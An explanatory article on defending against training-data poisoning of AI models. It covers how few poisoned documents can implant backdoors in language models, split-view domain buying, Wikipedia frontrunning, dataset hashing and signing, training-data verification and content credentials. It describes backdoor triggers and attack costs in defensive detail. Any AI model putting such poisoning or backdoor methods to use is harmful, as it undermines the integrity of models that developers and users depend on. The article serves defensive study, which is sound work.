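# Defences against training-data poisoning: signed data, training on subsets, and controlled perturbation

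## What training-data poisoning is and where a defence can act

Training-data poisoning means deliberately planting or altering training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, on text from the public web. Almost anyone can publish there, so an attacker can contribute to what a model learns without access to the finished model or the developer's computers. An example that an attacker has added or altered is a poison sample. The number of examples the attacker can add, remove or alter is the poisoning budget.

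Poisoning can serve three aims. The crudest is general degradation. If someone swaps the labels "spam" and "not spam" on many of a mail filter's training messages, the filter gets worse overall. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, put this kind of label flipping at one end of the range of attacks and backdoors at the other. A second aim is a targeted error, where the attacker wants a wrong answer on one chosen input or subject and no change elsewhere. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, planted question-and-answer pairs that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroen over Renault, and the models they trained leaned towards the favoured company.

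A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. For example, a chatbot might answer normally for months, then produce gibberish when a prompt includes a certain phrase. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because their inputs do not contain the trigger.

Inspecting the data does not always reveal poisoning. In a clean-label attack, each altered example still looks correctly labelled to a person. For example, a photograph of a dog may have the label "dog" but contain pixel changes too faint to see. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence in use. If a developer removes every document with strange strings of characters, an adaptive attacker uses ordinary words as the trigger.

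### The path of one web page

A recipe page with a comment section can become training data. The owner publishes the page, a crawler copies it, someone stores the copy, software extracts and filters the text, and a developer trains a model on what is left.

At the source, a page's owner can write anything, and so can anyone who comments. Graf and colleagues estimated how often planted comments would end up in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training sets draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then inserted comments into stored copies of those pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the copies through the extraction and filtering steps of Dolma 3, an openly documented training set. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters. The filters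 score each page as a whole, so a bad comment is more likely to pass if the rest of the page is good.

Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13% of all pages. To get 250 poisoned documents into the final training set, an attacker would therefore have to try about 190,000 pages. An attacker who targeted only pages with comments would have to try roughly 6,300, because the 3.4% rate would no longer apply. Both figures depend on one pipeline and on simulated posting. Spam protection on live sites would raise them, and commercial developers may filter differently.

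Some datasets, mostly of images, are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the contents later. Whoever gains control of a listed address between listing and download decides what the developer receives. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that poisoning 0.01% of the image dataset LAION-400M this way costs about $60. After download, an intruder or a dishonest employee can alter the stored files.

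Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from the whole collection, or corpus. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a far smaller set of example conversations, and often on judgements about which of two answers is better. People write and label much of this fine-tuning material. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that developers often gather it from outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. They add that researchers have studied the practicality of this attack much less than that of poisoning the web.

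### Where the defences sit

Proof of origin and integrity acts on the hand-overs: between listing and download, in storage, and between organisations. Its tools include the cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of a file changes, and the digital signature, which lets anyone check who approved a file. Both work only if the attacker arrives after someone trustworthy has settled what the data should be. They do not help against the comment under the recipe, because it was there before anyone took a fingerprint. Provenance, the record of where a piece of data came from and what was done to it, can help with somewhat earlier tampering if the attacker cannot falsify the record. A developer could learn from it that a page had an open comment form, and Graf and colleagues suggest giving such pages less weight. Watermarks, signals hidden in the content itself, can also carry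 information about origin if the attacker cannot remove or forge them.

Training on subsets acts after the corpus has been collected. Selection methods keep the examples that look trustworthy, which assumes that poison samples differ measurably from the rest. Voting methods can work without that assumption. They divide the data into separate parts, or shards, train a model on each, and take the majority answer. They require a poisoning budget small enough that the poison samples reach too few shards to change that answer.

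Deliberate perturbation alters the data just before training or alters the training process. Augmentation (training on altered copies, such as cropped pictures) and paraphrasing both assume that the poison depends on details that the alteration destroys. Adding random noise can give a guarantee without that assumption. So can differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much one training example can change the probability of any training outcome. These guarantees are useful only against few poison samples, because each additional one loosens the limit.

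Other defences inspect the finished model for signs of a backdoor. Li and colleagues class them separately, as post-training defences, and they fall outside these three families.

### The 250-document result

Several of these defences depend on the attacker planting only a little poisoned data, so it matters how much an attack needs. Earlier work on pretraining had mostly measured this amount as a percentage of the training data. That was reassuring for large models, since even 0.1% of a huge corpus is a lot of text to plant.

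Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested the assumption directly. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The usual dataset had about 20 tokens per parameter (a token is a word or a piece of one), a common rule for making good use of a fixed amount of computing. For the largest model, this came to 260 billion tokens. They also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount, so the smallest dataset had 6 billion tokens. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each dataset and repeated every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

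The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team measured it with perplexity, a score for how improbable each successive token is, which rises sharply when text turns random. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, and this twentyfold drop in share did not protect the larger model.

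Fine-tuning gave much the same picture. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available chat model, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted a curve to the results:

success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β is the number of poison samples. For an 80% success rate, the formula gives about 30 poison samples at n = 1,000 and about 34 at n = 100,000, so an attacker needs only about four more samples for a dataset a hundred times larger. The exact formula deserves little trust, since the team warns that other equations fit about as well, but the raw results also show the weak dependence on n.

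The limits are considerable, and the team states most of them. Gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the team chose it partly because it can be measured without fine-tuning. In its account of the work, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting material into a training set at all, regardless of the number of documents.

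The study also did not settle whether such backdoors survive the training that follows pretraining. In a side experiment with a different backdoor, which made models switch from English to German, Souly and colleagues trained poisoned models further on German questions with English answers. A hundred such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5-turbo, and it fell almost to zero in Pythia-6.9B, a smaller open model. But these examples directly targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot count on choosing examples that do so.

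### What later experiments add

*SilentCall* (2026) also found that the number of poison samples mattered and their share did not, but its results are evidence against 250 as a general threshold. It covers 161 fine-tuning runs on one model of 4 billion parameters, with a backdoor that made the model issue hidden calls to outside software. The backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poison samples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

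The strongest challenge comes from Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the pretraining data, aiming to make the models produce a harmful command, then gave the models full later training on clean data to turn them into agents, programs that carry out commands on a user's computer. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded in 0% of tests at all three model sizes, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When they poisoned 0.1% of the corpus and used the more effective of two triggers, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts.

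There is little evidence between those extremes. With the weaker trigger, 50,000 poisoned documents gave final success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% at the three sizes in ascending order. Neither the number of poisoned documents nor their share of the data explains that pattern. Each of these results, like those with 250 documents, comes from a single run, so chance may account for much of the variation.

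Studies disagree on how well poisoning survives later training. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment in which poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data left measurable effects after later training for three of four aims; the exception was a backdoor meant to switch off a model's refusals. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), clean training on preferences between answers deactivated a backdoor that poisoned fine-tuning had installed. Graf and colleagues found that their planted bias faded more in larger models. At the highest dose, the smallest model kept 7.4 of 18.6 percentage points after fine-tuning, while the largest, at 1.3 billion parameters, kept 2.6 of 19.0. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models retained more. This may be entirely because Graf and colleagues planted a mild preference between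 car makers and Hu and colleagues planted a fixed command, but nobody has tested both in one set-up.

A defence should be judged against a count of poisoned documents rather than a percentage, because the same percentage may be harmless in a small corpus and harmful in a large one. Suppose a filter leaves one document in a million poisoned. In a corpus of 100 million documents, that is 100 poisoned documents, too few for the gibberish backdoor in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. In a corpus of a billion, it is 1,000, four times the number that sufficed. A defence tested only against "1% poison" on a small dataset could therefore fail on a large one at a far lower percentage.

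The percentage of poisoned examples still matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model on poisoned data meant to make it answer in German whenever a prompt began with a certain name. With the training set fixed at 30,000 examples, the attack's success rate peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the examples (9,000) were poisoned and fell to 0% when all of them were. Adding clean examples to a fixed amount of poison made this backdoor stronger. One attack on image models, discussed under augmentation and paraphrase, also depends on the percentage. A useful report of a defence test includes the number and percentage of poisoned examples and the behaviour planted.

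### Measured success and proved limits

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted. The rate depends on what counts as a case. Hu and colleagues report 92.7% with 32 attempts allowed per prompt; with a single attempt, the rate for the same models was 50.9%. Comparing low success rates therefore requires checking how each one was counted.

Clean accuracy is accuracy on ordinary test inputs when no attack has taken place. Comparing it with and without a defence shows what the defence costs on a normal day. (Souly and colleagues attach the name to something else, the share of trigger-free prompts on which a poisoned model still behaves normally.)

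The other two measures come from proofs. Write D for the training set and f_D(x) for the prediction on input x by a model trained on D. The certified radius of that prediction is a number r for which one can prove that

f_D′(x) = f_D(x) for every training set D′ that an attacker can make from D by adding, removing or altering at most r examples.

The certified radius is the poisoning budget up to which a prediction provably stays the same. Certified accuracy at a budget of r is the share of test inputs that the model predicts correctly and whose certified radius is at least r. For example, if the defended model gets 800 of 1,000 test pictures right, and 500 of those 800 have a certified radius of 10 or more, certified accuracy at a budget of 10 is 50%. Certified accuracy never rises as the budget grows.

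An experiment measures how well a defence holds against the attacks tried. A better attack may exist, so the measured accuracy under attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A proof covers every attack within the stated budget, including attacks not yet invented, so certified accuracy is a lower bound. For the same model, test inputs and budget, the true worst case lies between the two, and the gap can be wide. A defence may stop every known attack yet have a certified accuracy of 20%, or no certificate at all.

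Each kind of evidence can also mislead in its own way. The 0% that Hu and colleagues measured with 250 documents applies only to the poison they wrote, and 250 documents written by someone else might work. A proof holds only if the developer trains exactly as the theorem requires and the attacker stays within the budget. A certified radius of 50 does not guarantee protection against 51 poison samples.

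## Hashing and signing datasets

Hashes and signatures can protect a dataset only after someone has approved it. They can reveal any tampering between approval and training, even a single altered label.

### From files to a signed root

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. A dataset's creator could hash the whole collection as one long file. That would show that something had changed but not where, and anyone checking one item would have to download the whole dataset.

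A Merkle tree, a tree of hashes with a single root, solves both problems. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, describes one for sound recordings of passing vehicles. Its lowest level has one hash, or leaf, per recording:

leaf = H(identifier ‖ label ‖ H(audio file) ‖ H(features))

H is the hash function, ‖ means joining end to end, and the features are the processed version of the sound that the model trains on. Software joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until one hash remains, the root. With four recordings, the tree is:

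A = H(leaf 1 ‖ leaf 2)

B = H(leaf 3 ‖ leaf 4)

root = H(A ‖ B)

Suppose an attacker changes the label of recording 3 from "truck" to "car" and leaves the audio alone. This changes leaf 3, which changes B, which changes the root. Leaves 1, 2 and 4 and A stay the same. Someone who kept the original tree can therefore follow the mismatches from the root down to recording 3.

The tree also gives a short proof that an item belongs to the dataset. For recording 3, the owner supplies leaf 4 and A. The checker computes leaf 3 from the recording, then B, then the root, and compares the result with the published root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree, and each extra level doubles the number of items the tree can hold. A tree with 30 levels can hold 2³⁰ items, or about 1.07 billion, and at 32 bytes per hash its proofs take 960 bytes each.

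A root is useful only if the developer knows that it came from the right place. Stokes, England and Kane, in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, describe a full procedure, which they built as a web service at Microsoft by extending a system for authenticating news media (a relative of the content credentials discussed under "Origin records and watermarks"). Their version lists the hashes of consecutive chunks of the dataset instead of reducing them to a root, but the steps are the same with a tree:

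1. The dataset's creator hashes the data and the labels.
2. The creator writes a manifest, a small file that contains the hashes and facts such as the dataset's source and copyright.
3. The creator signs the manifest with a private key. A certificate authority, a company that checks identities, has issued a certificate linking the matching public key to the creator's name.
4. The creator enters the manifest, or its hash, in an append-only log, a record that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to change or delete old ones. The log returns a receipt.
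5. Before training, the developer checks the signature and the receipt, hashes the data again, compares the results with the manifest, and stops if anything differs.

The log adds two protections to the signature. Stokes and colleagues explain that it records the order in which people published things, whereas the date on a bare signature comes from a clock that an attacker may have set. A public log also makes it harder for a dataset's maintainer to give different signed versions to different customers, because all the versions would appear in the log. Stokes and colleagues did not test their system against a poisoning attack, so the argument for it depends on the known strength of hashes and signatures. Two attacks on real datasets show when hashes and signatures help.

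### Buying expired domains

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed how an attacker can poison image datasets that contain only web addresses and captions. If the owner of a listed domain name stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and return any picture from the old addresses. A developer who then downloads the dataset's images may receive a different picture from the one the maintainer saw, so the paper calls this split-view poisoning.

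The $60 estimate for LAION-400M mentioned earlier comes from this work. At July 2023 prices, $60 a year bought control of at least 0.01% of each dataset examined, which is about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, Carlini and colleagues report shares of 0.02% to 0.79% in their summary, but 0.01% to 0.61% in their figures for individual datasets. The table below uses the individual figures, and its last column multiplies each share by the size of the dataset.

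| Dataset | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys (at least) | Pictures that $1,000 buys (roughly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | 0.32% | 190 |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,600 |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 200,000 |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 750,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | 0.01% | 230,000 |

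The oldest dataset has the largest share of expired domains, but an attacker can control far more images in the large, recent datasets for the same money.

An attacker who buys a domain controls its pictures but not their captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues tested whether controlling the pictures was enough to poison a model. They picked pictures with suitable captions on domains costing $1,000 in total, replaced 1,000 of them (0.00025% of the dataset) in their own copy of LAION-400M, and trained an image model on the result. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture in 60% of cases. A second version, meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsafe, succeeded in over 90% of cases.

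The team also bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error instead of a picture. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They checked two of the datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none.

A hash check stops split-view poisoning. The maintainer hashes each picture on collecting it and publishes the hash alongside the picture's web address. The developer's download software hashes each downloaded file and discards it if the hashes differ. An attacker who owns the domain cannot feasibly make a poisoned picture with the same hash as the original, so the software will discard any substitute.

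The maintainer has to hash the pictures when first downloading them. Collecting COYO-700M took nearly a year, so by the day it was released, 0.1% of its pictures were hosted on expired domains that could be bought for less than $1,000 in total. A maintainer who downloaded the pictures again at release to hash them could publish hashes of pictures an attacker had substituted.

Hashes also protect a dataset only if the people downloading it check them. Two of the older datasets, PubFig and FaceScrub, came with hashes. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each and found that only one of the six verified the hashes. After the team reported the problem, six datasets published SHA-256 hashes of their pictures. The team also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the tool that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged.

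### What a strict check throws away

A strict hash check discards a lot of harmless data. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Websites routinely resize, crop and recompress pictures, and any of these changes the hash. When the team searched the dataset's larger domains for attacks, the worst they found was a domain dealer returning advertisements, so nearly all of the discarded pictures were probably harmless.

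A perceptual hash is a more tolerant check because it stays the same, or nearly so, when a picture changes only slightly. COYO-700M came with hashes of this kind. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so Carlini and colleagues reject it as a defence. Distributing the pictures themselves would avoid the loss of pictures that a strict check causes, but storage costs, privacy and copyright usually prevent that. This loss is small when a dataset is new and becomes large as it ages.

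### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its site instead of allowing crawlers to copy the live version for training data. The English edition publishes them on the 1st and 20th of each month. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, so a malicious edit made at a random time will rarely be in a snapshot.

Carlini and colleagues described an attack they named frontrunning, in which an attacker edits an article shortly before a snapshot copies it, rather than at a random time. The snapshot software copies articles in order of their identification numbers, at a steady pace, and Wikimedia publishes the starting time. The team could use earlier snapshots to predict when the software would reach a given article, in most cases to within about 30 minutes. The snapshot keeps the attacker's edit even if an editor reverts it soon after the article is copied.

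To estimate how often it would work, they combined the errors in their predictions with 18 months of data on how quickly editors revert changes. An edit fails if it comes after the software has copied the article, or so early that someone reverts it first. For an edit made at a fixed offset from the predicted time, the expected success rate is the average over all articles of

(1 if the edit is in time, otherwise 0) × (1 − probability that someone reverts it before the copy)

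At the best offset, this was 6.5%. At that rate, an attacker would have to edit about 3,800 articles to get 250 poisoned ones into a single snapshot.

The team calculated the estimate without making any edits. It assumes that an attacker makes one attempt per article and faces the least favourable copying time that the data allow, and both assumptions make it too low. But it ignores limits on how fast an account can edit and the blocking of vandals, which would make an attack on thousands of articles much harder. Many smaller editions looked more vulnerable. Of 35 other languages, 22 had a higher rate than English, and the highest was 25.3%.

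A signature does not help here. If Wikimedia signed every snapshot, it would hash the articles after copying them, with the malicious edit already included. The developer's check would succeed because the file would be exactly what Wikimedia published.

Carlini and colleagues propose changing the timing of the snapshot. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker would not know when to edit each one. If reverting vandalism takes 2.5 hours on average and the copying lasts 24 hours, the snapshot would capture a malicious edit in only about 2.5/24 of articles, leaving roughly 90% protected. This assumes that the attacker does not use new accounts to restore the edit each time someone removes it.

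The other remedy is to delay each snapshot and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in the meantime. According to the team's figures, editors catch about 50% of reverted edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. A one-day delay would therefore cut the share of vandalism that gets through from 50% to 10%. Attackers could still target articles that few people watch, or make edits that look correct to a moderator and affect only a model.

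Delay works for Wikipedia because it has moderators. A general crawl such as Common Crawl has nobody to review changes and no earlier trusted version to compare with. Carlini and colleagues offer no comparable remedy for such crawls, but they suggest that a developer might accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to control many sites.

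### Checking signatures on graphics processors

An insider can alter files long after a developer has downloaded and checked them, so the safest time to check data is immediately before use. This can be slow because ordinary signing tools read a file from start to finish on the central processor (CPU). Gan and Ghodsi (2025) report in *Sentry* that hashing GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds this way. Their system, also called Sentry, hashes data on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that most developers use for training, as the data arrives in GPU memory. It signs with Sigstore, an existing service that ties each signature to an identity and records it in a public log.

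Developers usually shuffle their training data and often mix several sources, which causes trouble for a Merkle tree because its root depends on the order of the leaves. For datasets, Sentry uses lattice hashing instead. The software turns each item x into a list of numbers h(x) and adds the lists position by position, keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number q:

hash of dataset S = Σ h(x) mod q, summed over every x in S

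Sentry keeps a running total for each source as the batches pass through, and shuffling them doesn't affect the totals because a sum does not depend on order. After the last batch, Sentry compares each total with the one the source's provider signed.

Gan and Ghodsi compared Sentry's speed mainly with a CPU's. Sentry hashed datasets up to 180 times as fast and models up to 269 times as fast. If the 269-fold gain and the 26 seconds refer to the same hash function, Sentry hashed the 8.6 gigabytes of GPT2-XL in about a tenth of a second, or roughly 90 gigabytes per second. That would be a best case, for data already in the GPU's memory.

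The tests of the dataset check used CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training pictures, and Hellaswag, which has about 40,000 short texts. On the CPU, with 32 items per batch, the check took 41% of the time needed to load and prepare the pictures and 76% for the texts. With Sentry, it took 13% and 5% at the same batch size, and 15% and 7% with 512 items per batch. The extra records made CIFAR10 6.5% larger on disk and Hellaswag 5% larger. The overhead looks tolerable, although both datasets are tiny compared with a web-scale corpus.

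These measurements do not reflect how late the design detects altered data. The totals are complete only after a full pass through the dataset, so by the time a check fails, the model has already trained on the altered data. A developer who makes many passes through a small dataset loses one pass. Developers of large language models may use most of their corpus only once, so they would learn of the failure at the end of training. Signing the corpus in many smaller pieces would let them detect alterations sooner.

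Labels may also be unprotected. Gan and Ghodsi define a picture's hash as a hash of its pixels, so unless the software also hashes the label, an attacker could change "truck" to "car" without affecting the total.

### A signed pipeline for audio

Dahme tested how much damage changed labels can do, using about 9,600 recordings of vehicles at road junctions in Melbourne, of which 2.7% are trucks. He relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, and trained a small sound classifier. Averaged over three runs, it classified 95.7% of the trucks in the test set as cars, while overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Getting every example wrong in a class that makes up 2.7% of the test data can lower overall accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points.

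The trucks were an easy target because the training set contained only about 182 of them, so changing 48 labels affected 26%. One row of the results lists 192 changed truck labels, which is more than the total number of trucks, so the exact figures call for some caution.

As a defence, Dahme put the label into each leaf of the Merkle tree described above. The training program recomputes the root before loading any data and stops if the result differs from the recorded root. Dahme implemented this check and showed it rejecting a poisoned list of labels. It would detect any change to labels, audio or features made after the root was recorded.

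The rest of the design is a proposal. Every stage of the pipeline, from recording to training, would sign its output, and the next stage would verify the signature before using that output. The root would go into a public log. Dahme reports no tests of the signatures or the log. His table of which controls would catch which attack also appears to be based on reasoning, and he gives no measurements to support it.

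Dahme also overstates what the design does when he writes that it removes the trust that both of his attacks exploit. His list of possible attackers includes a compromised labelling company, which would deliver wrong labels before anyone computed the root. If the company signed its own work, the signature would be valid. Checking accuracy separately for each class, which he also recommends, would expose this attack whoever carried it out, provided the test labels were correct.

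### Proving that a model came from the signed data

Signing a dataset does not prove that a particular model was trained on exactly that data. A developer could sign one dataset and train on another, or add documents without listing them. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), which uses Merkle trees to keep records of training data for sale, states that its method establishes the integrity of the records but not the correctness of the training.

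Repeating the training and comparing hashes does not work either. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that small differences in GPU scheduling and rounding add up over millions of steps. Two untampered runs of the same procedure therefore produce different models, so a mismatch is not evidence of tampering.

The problem matters most to customers, regulators and others who do not want to take the developer's word. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposed tests they could use. The developer gives a verifier the data, code, settings and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at intervals during training).

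One safeguard ties the training run to the dataset in advance. The developer computes a number, the seed, from the hashes of all n training examples and a short random number r:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order of the training data. Changing one bit of one example would change both. A dishonest developer therefore cannot finish training and then construct an innocent-looking dataset that fits the result.

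The verifier next tests whether the model learned from the data at the claimed time. For an example d and a checkpoint W, Choi and colleagues define

memorisation(d, W) = average loss on unseen data − loss on d

They found that this difference in loss, a measure of prediction error, is usually largest at the first checkpoint after the model has trained on d, and then fades. If the claimed data do not show the peak there, something is wrong. Testing 1% of the examples is enough, and together with the hashing this adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. For suspicious stretches, the verifier can also repeat the training from one checkpoint to the next and check whether the result is close enough, which takes more computation.

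These tests, run on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, detected checkpoints joined together from two different runs, invented checkpoints, and data that the developer had skipped but claimed to have used. Hidden additions were harder to detect, because a verifier cannot test for memorisation of documents it does not know about. Repeating part of the training revealed additions as small as 5% extra computer code in one stretch between checkpoints. Each stretch covered about 490 million tokens, so that addition was about 25 million tokens. The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments totalled roughly 420,000 tokens, about one sixtieth as many. Choi and colleagues say their method cannot yet detect inserted backdoors. They also do not prove that the tests would catch a cleverer developer, and the method does not cover reinforcement learning, where the training data do not exist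 in advance.

Newer proposals replace some of this statistical evidence with commitments, hashes that a developer publishes and cannot later change. In *OVIG* (2026), the developer publishes Merkle roots of the starting model and the dataset before training, and a committee can replay parts of the run. *Training Witnesses* (2026) extends the commitments to the model's parameters, the data and the training algorithm's internal state throughout the run, so that someone can challenge a step later. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that each batch came from the committed dataset without revealing the data.

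Such schemes can fail if the developer sees the audit data before committing to a model or a training set, because the developer can then forge training data to suit the audit. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined earlier protocols for proving facts about a model without revealing it. Most either did not specify when the developer sees the audit data or assumed that the developer was honest.

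Even a flawless proof would show only that a model came from a particular dataset, including any poison samples in it.

### Where the protection ends

Checking the signature doesn't detect the Wikipedia edit or the labelling company's wrong labels, because both enter the dataset before it is signed. Signing earlier helps only if the earlier version is clean. If a photographer signs a picture, the signature could expose changes a website makes later, but not poisoning the photographer did before signing.

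A dishonest dataset creator can also obtain a valid certificate and sign poisoned files, because a certificate authority checks the creator's identity but not their data. A log would preserve evidence of who published the files, which might deter a company with a reputation to lose but not someone using a throwaway identity.

An attacker can also take control of an honest signer's systems. Cesarano and Monperrus describe an early 2026 attack on LiteLLM, which is widely used AI software. The attackers compromised a component of its automated build system and published a version that stole passwords and keys. Signatures from a compromised system are still valid, because the legitimate system made them. A dataset from an automated pipeline has the same weakness. If an attacker alters the data before the signing step, the pipeline will sign the altered version.

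An attacker who steals a private key can sign a poisoned dataset without using the signer's systems. The dataset will pass the developer's check until the key's owner discovers the theft and has the certificate cancelled. If developers accept only datasets that appear in a public log, the attacker has to add an entry there, and an owner who watches the log can notice it. The log also shows which entries date from before the theft, so older datasets need not become suspect. Neither the log nor cancelling the certificate helps a developer who trained on the poisoned dataset before anyone noticed.

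Dahme raises a longer-term version of the same problem. A sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break the signature schemes in common use today, letting an attacker forge records for old datasets. He therefore chose ML-DSA-65, a 2024 signature standard designed to withstand such computers.

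## Origin records and watermarks

By the time someone signs a dataset, a picture in it may have passed through a camera, an editing program and several websites. A record attached to the picture itself could cover those earlier steps.

### What a content credential contains

The main standard for such records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The group calls these records content credentials.

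Suppose a photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard. The camera first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture, such as when it was taken. The C2PA specification requires one assertion to contain a hash of the picture, which ties the assertions to that file. The camera then lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a private key, and stores the assertions, claim and signature in the picture's file.

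The photographer next crops the picture in an editing program. The program checks the camera's credential and makes a new one, which includes the old credential and the result of the check. The new credential lists the original picture as its "parent", records the crop, and contains a hash of the cropped file and the program's signature. If someone later pastes the dog into a collage, the collage's credential lists the picture as a "component".

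To verify the cropped picture, software checks the latest signature, checks that the signer's certificate comes from an issuer on a trusted list, and hashes the file. It can also check the camera's signature, but it cannot recompute the camera's hash without the uncropped picture. The result therefore depends on the editing program having recorded its edits accurately.

The history may also have gaps. If someone edits the picture in a program that ignores the standard, a later program can still add a new credential. Trust then depends on the latest signer (C2PA, 2025).

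A successful check shows that a particular signer made certain claims about a file, and that nobody has changed the claims or the hashed parts of the file since. It does not show that the claims are true, as C2PA states, or that the picture is safe to train on. An attacker could open the dog picture in an editor that supports C2PA, add the faint pixel changes of a clean-label attack, and export it with a valid credential. The credential would record an edit, but many harmless pictures also have credentials that record edits.

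The hash also covers only the picture's file, not the web page around it. An attacker could publish a properly signed picture of a dog with the caption "cat", and a crawler that collects pictures with their captions would copy both.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI and other agencies, recommends content credentials for tracking the origin of training data but warns that they do not establish whether content is true. The credentials are most useful to a developer who already trusts certain publishers and wants to confirm that a picture came from one of them.

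### Flaws in the standard

The standard has weaknesses even in the narrower task of showing who signed a file and that the file is unchanged. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed versions 2.2 to 2.4 and concluded that none of them achieves its stated security goals.

In one example, Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one checking tool still reported the signature as valid, another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The standard does not require software to check for revoked certificates, so an attacker can keep using a stolen or misused key long after its owner has reported the problem.

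Other flaws matter less for poisoning. The standard lets a signer leave parts of a file out of the hash, and Golaszewski and colleagues used this to change the location recorded in a picture from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating its credential. They could also replace the trusted timestamp on a signature. Most image models train on pixels and captions, so a false location or date would not affect them directly. A false date could still mislead a developer who selects data by date.

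Credentials can also stop working with age. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. C2PA's remedy is to add a trusted timestamp before the signing certificate expires, but verifying an archive of old pictures would depend on many signers having done so. Golaszewski and colleagues acknowledge that version 2.3 of the C2PA specification adopted some of their suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

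### When a website removes the credential

Most credentials are stored inside the file, so they are easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading pictures remove them. A missing credential is therefore not evidence of tampering.

C2PA addresses this by keeping a copy of the credential in an online repository, where it can be found using either a watermark that carries an identifier or a fingerprint of the picture. Like a perceptual hash, a fingerprint tolerates small changes. Fingerprints can match the wrong picture, so C2PA recommends that a person review the result, which is impractical for millions of pictures.

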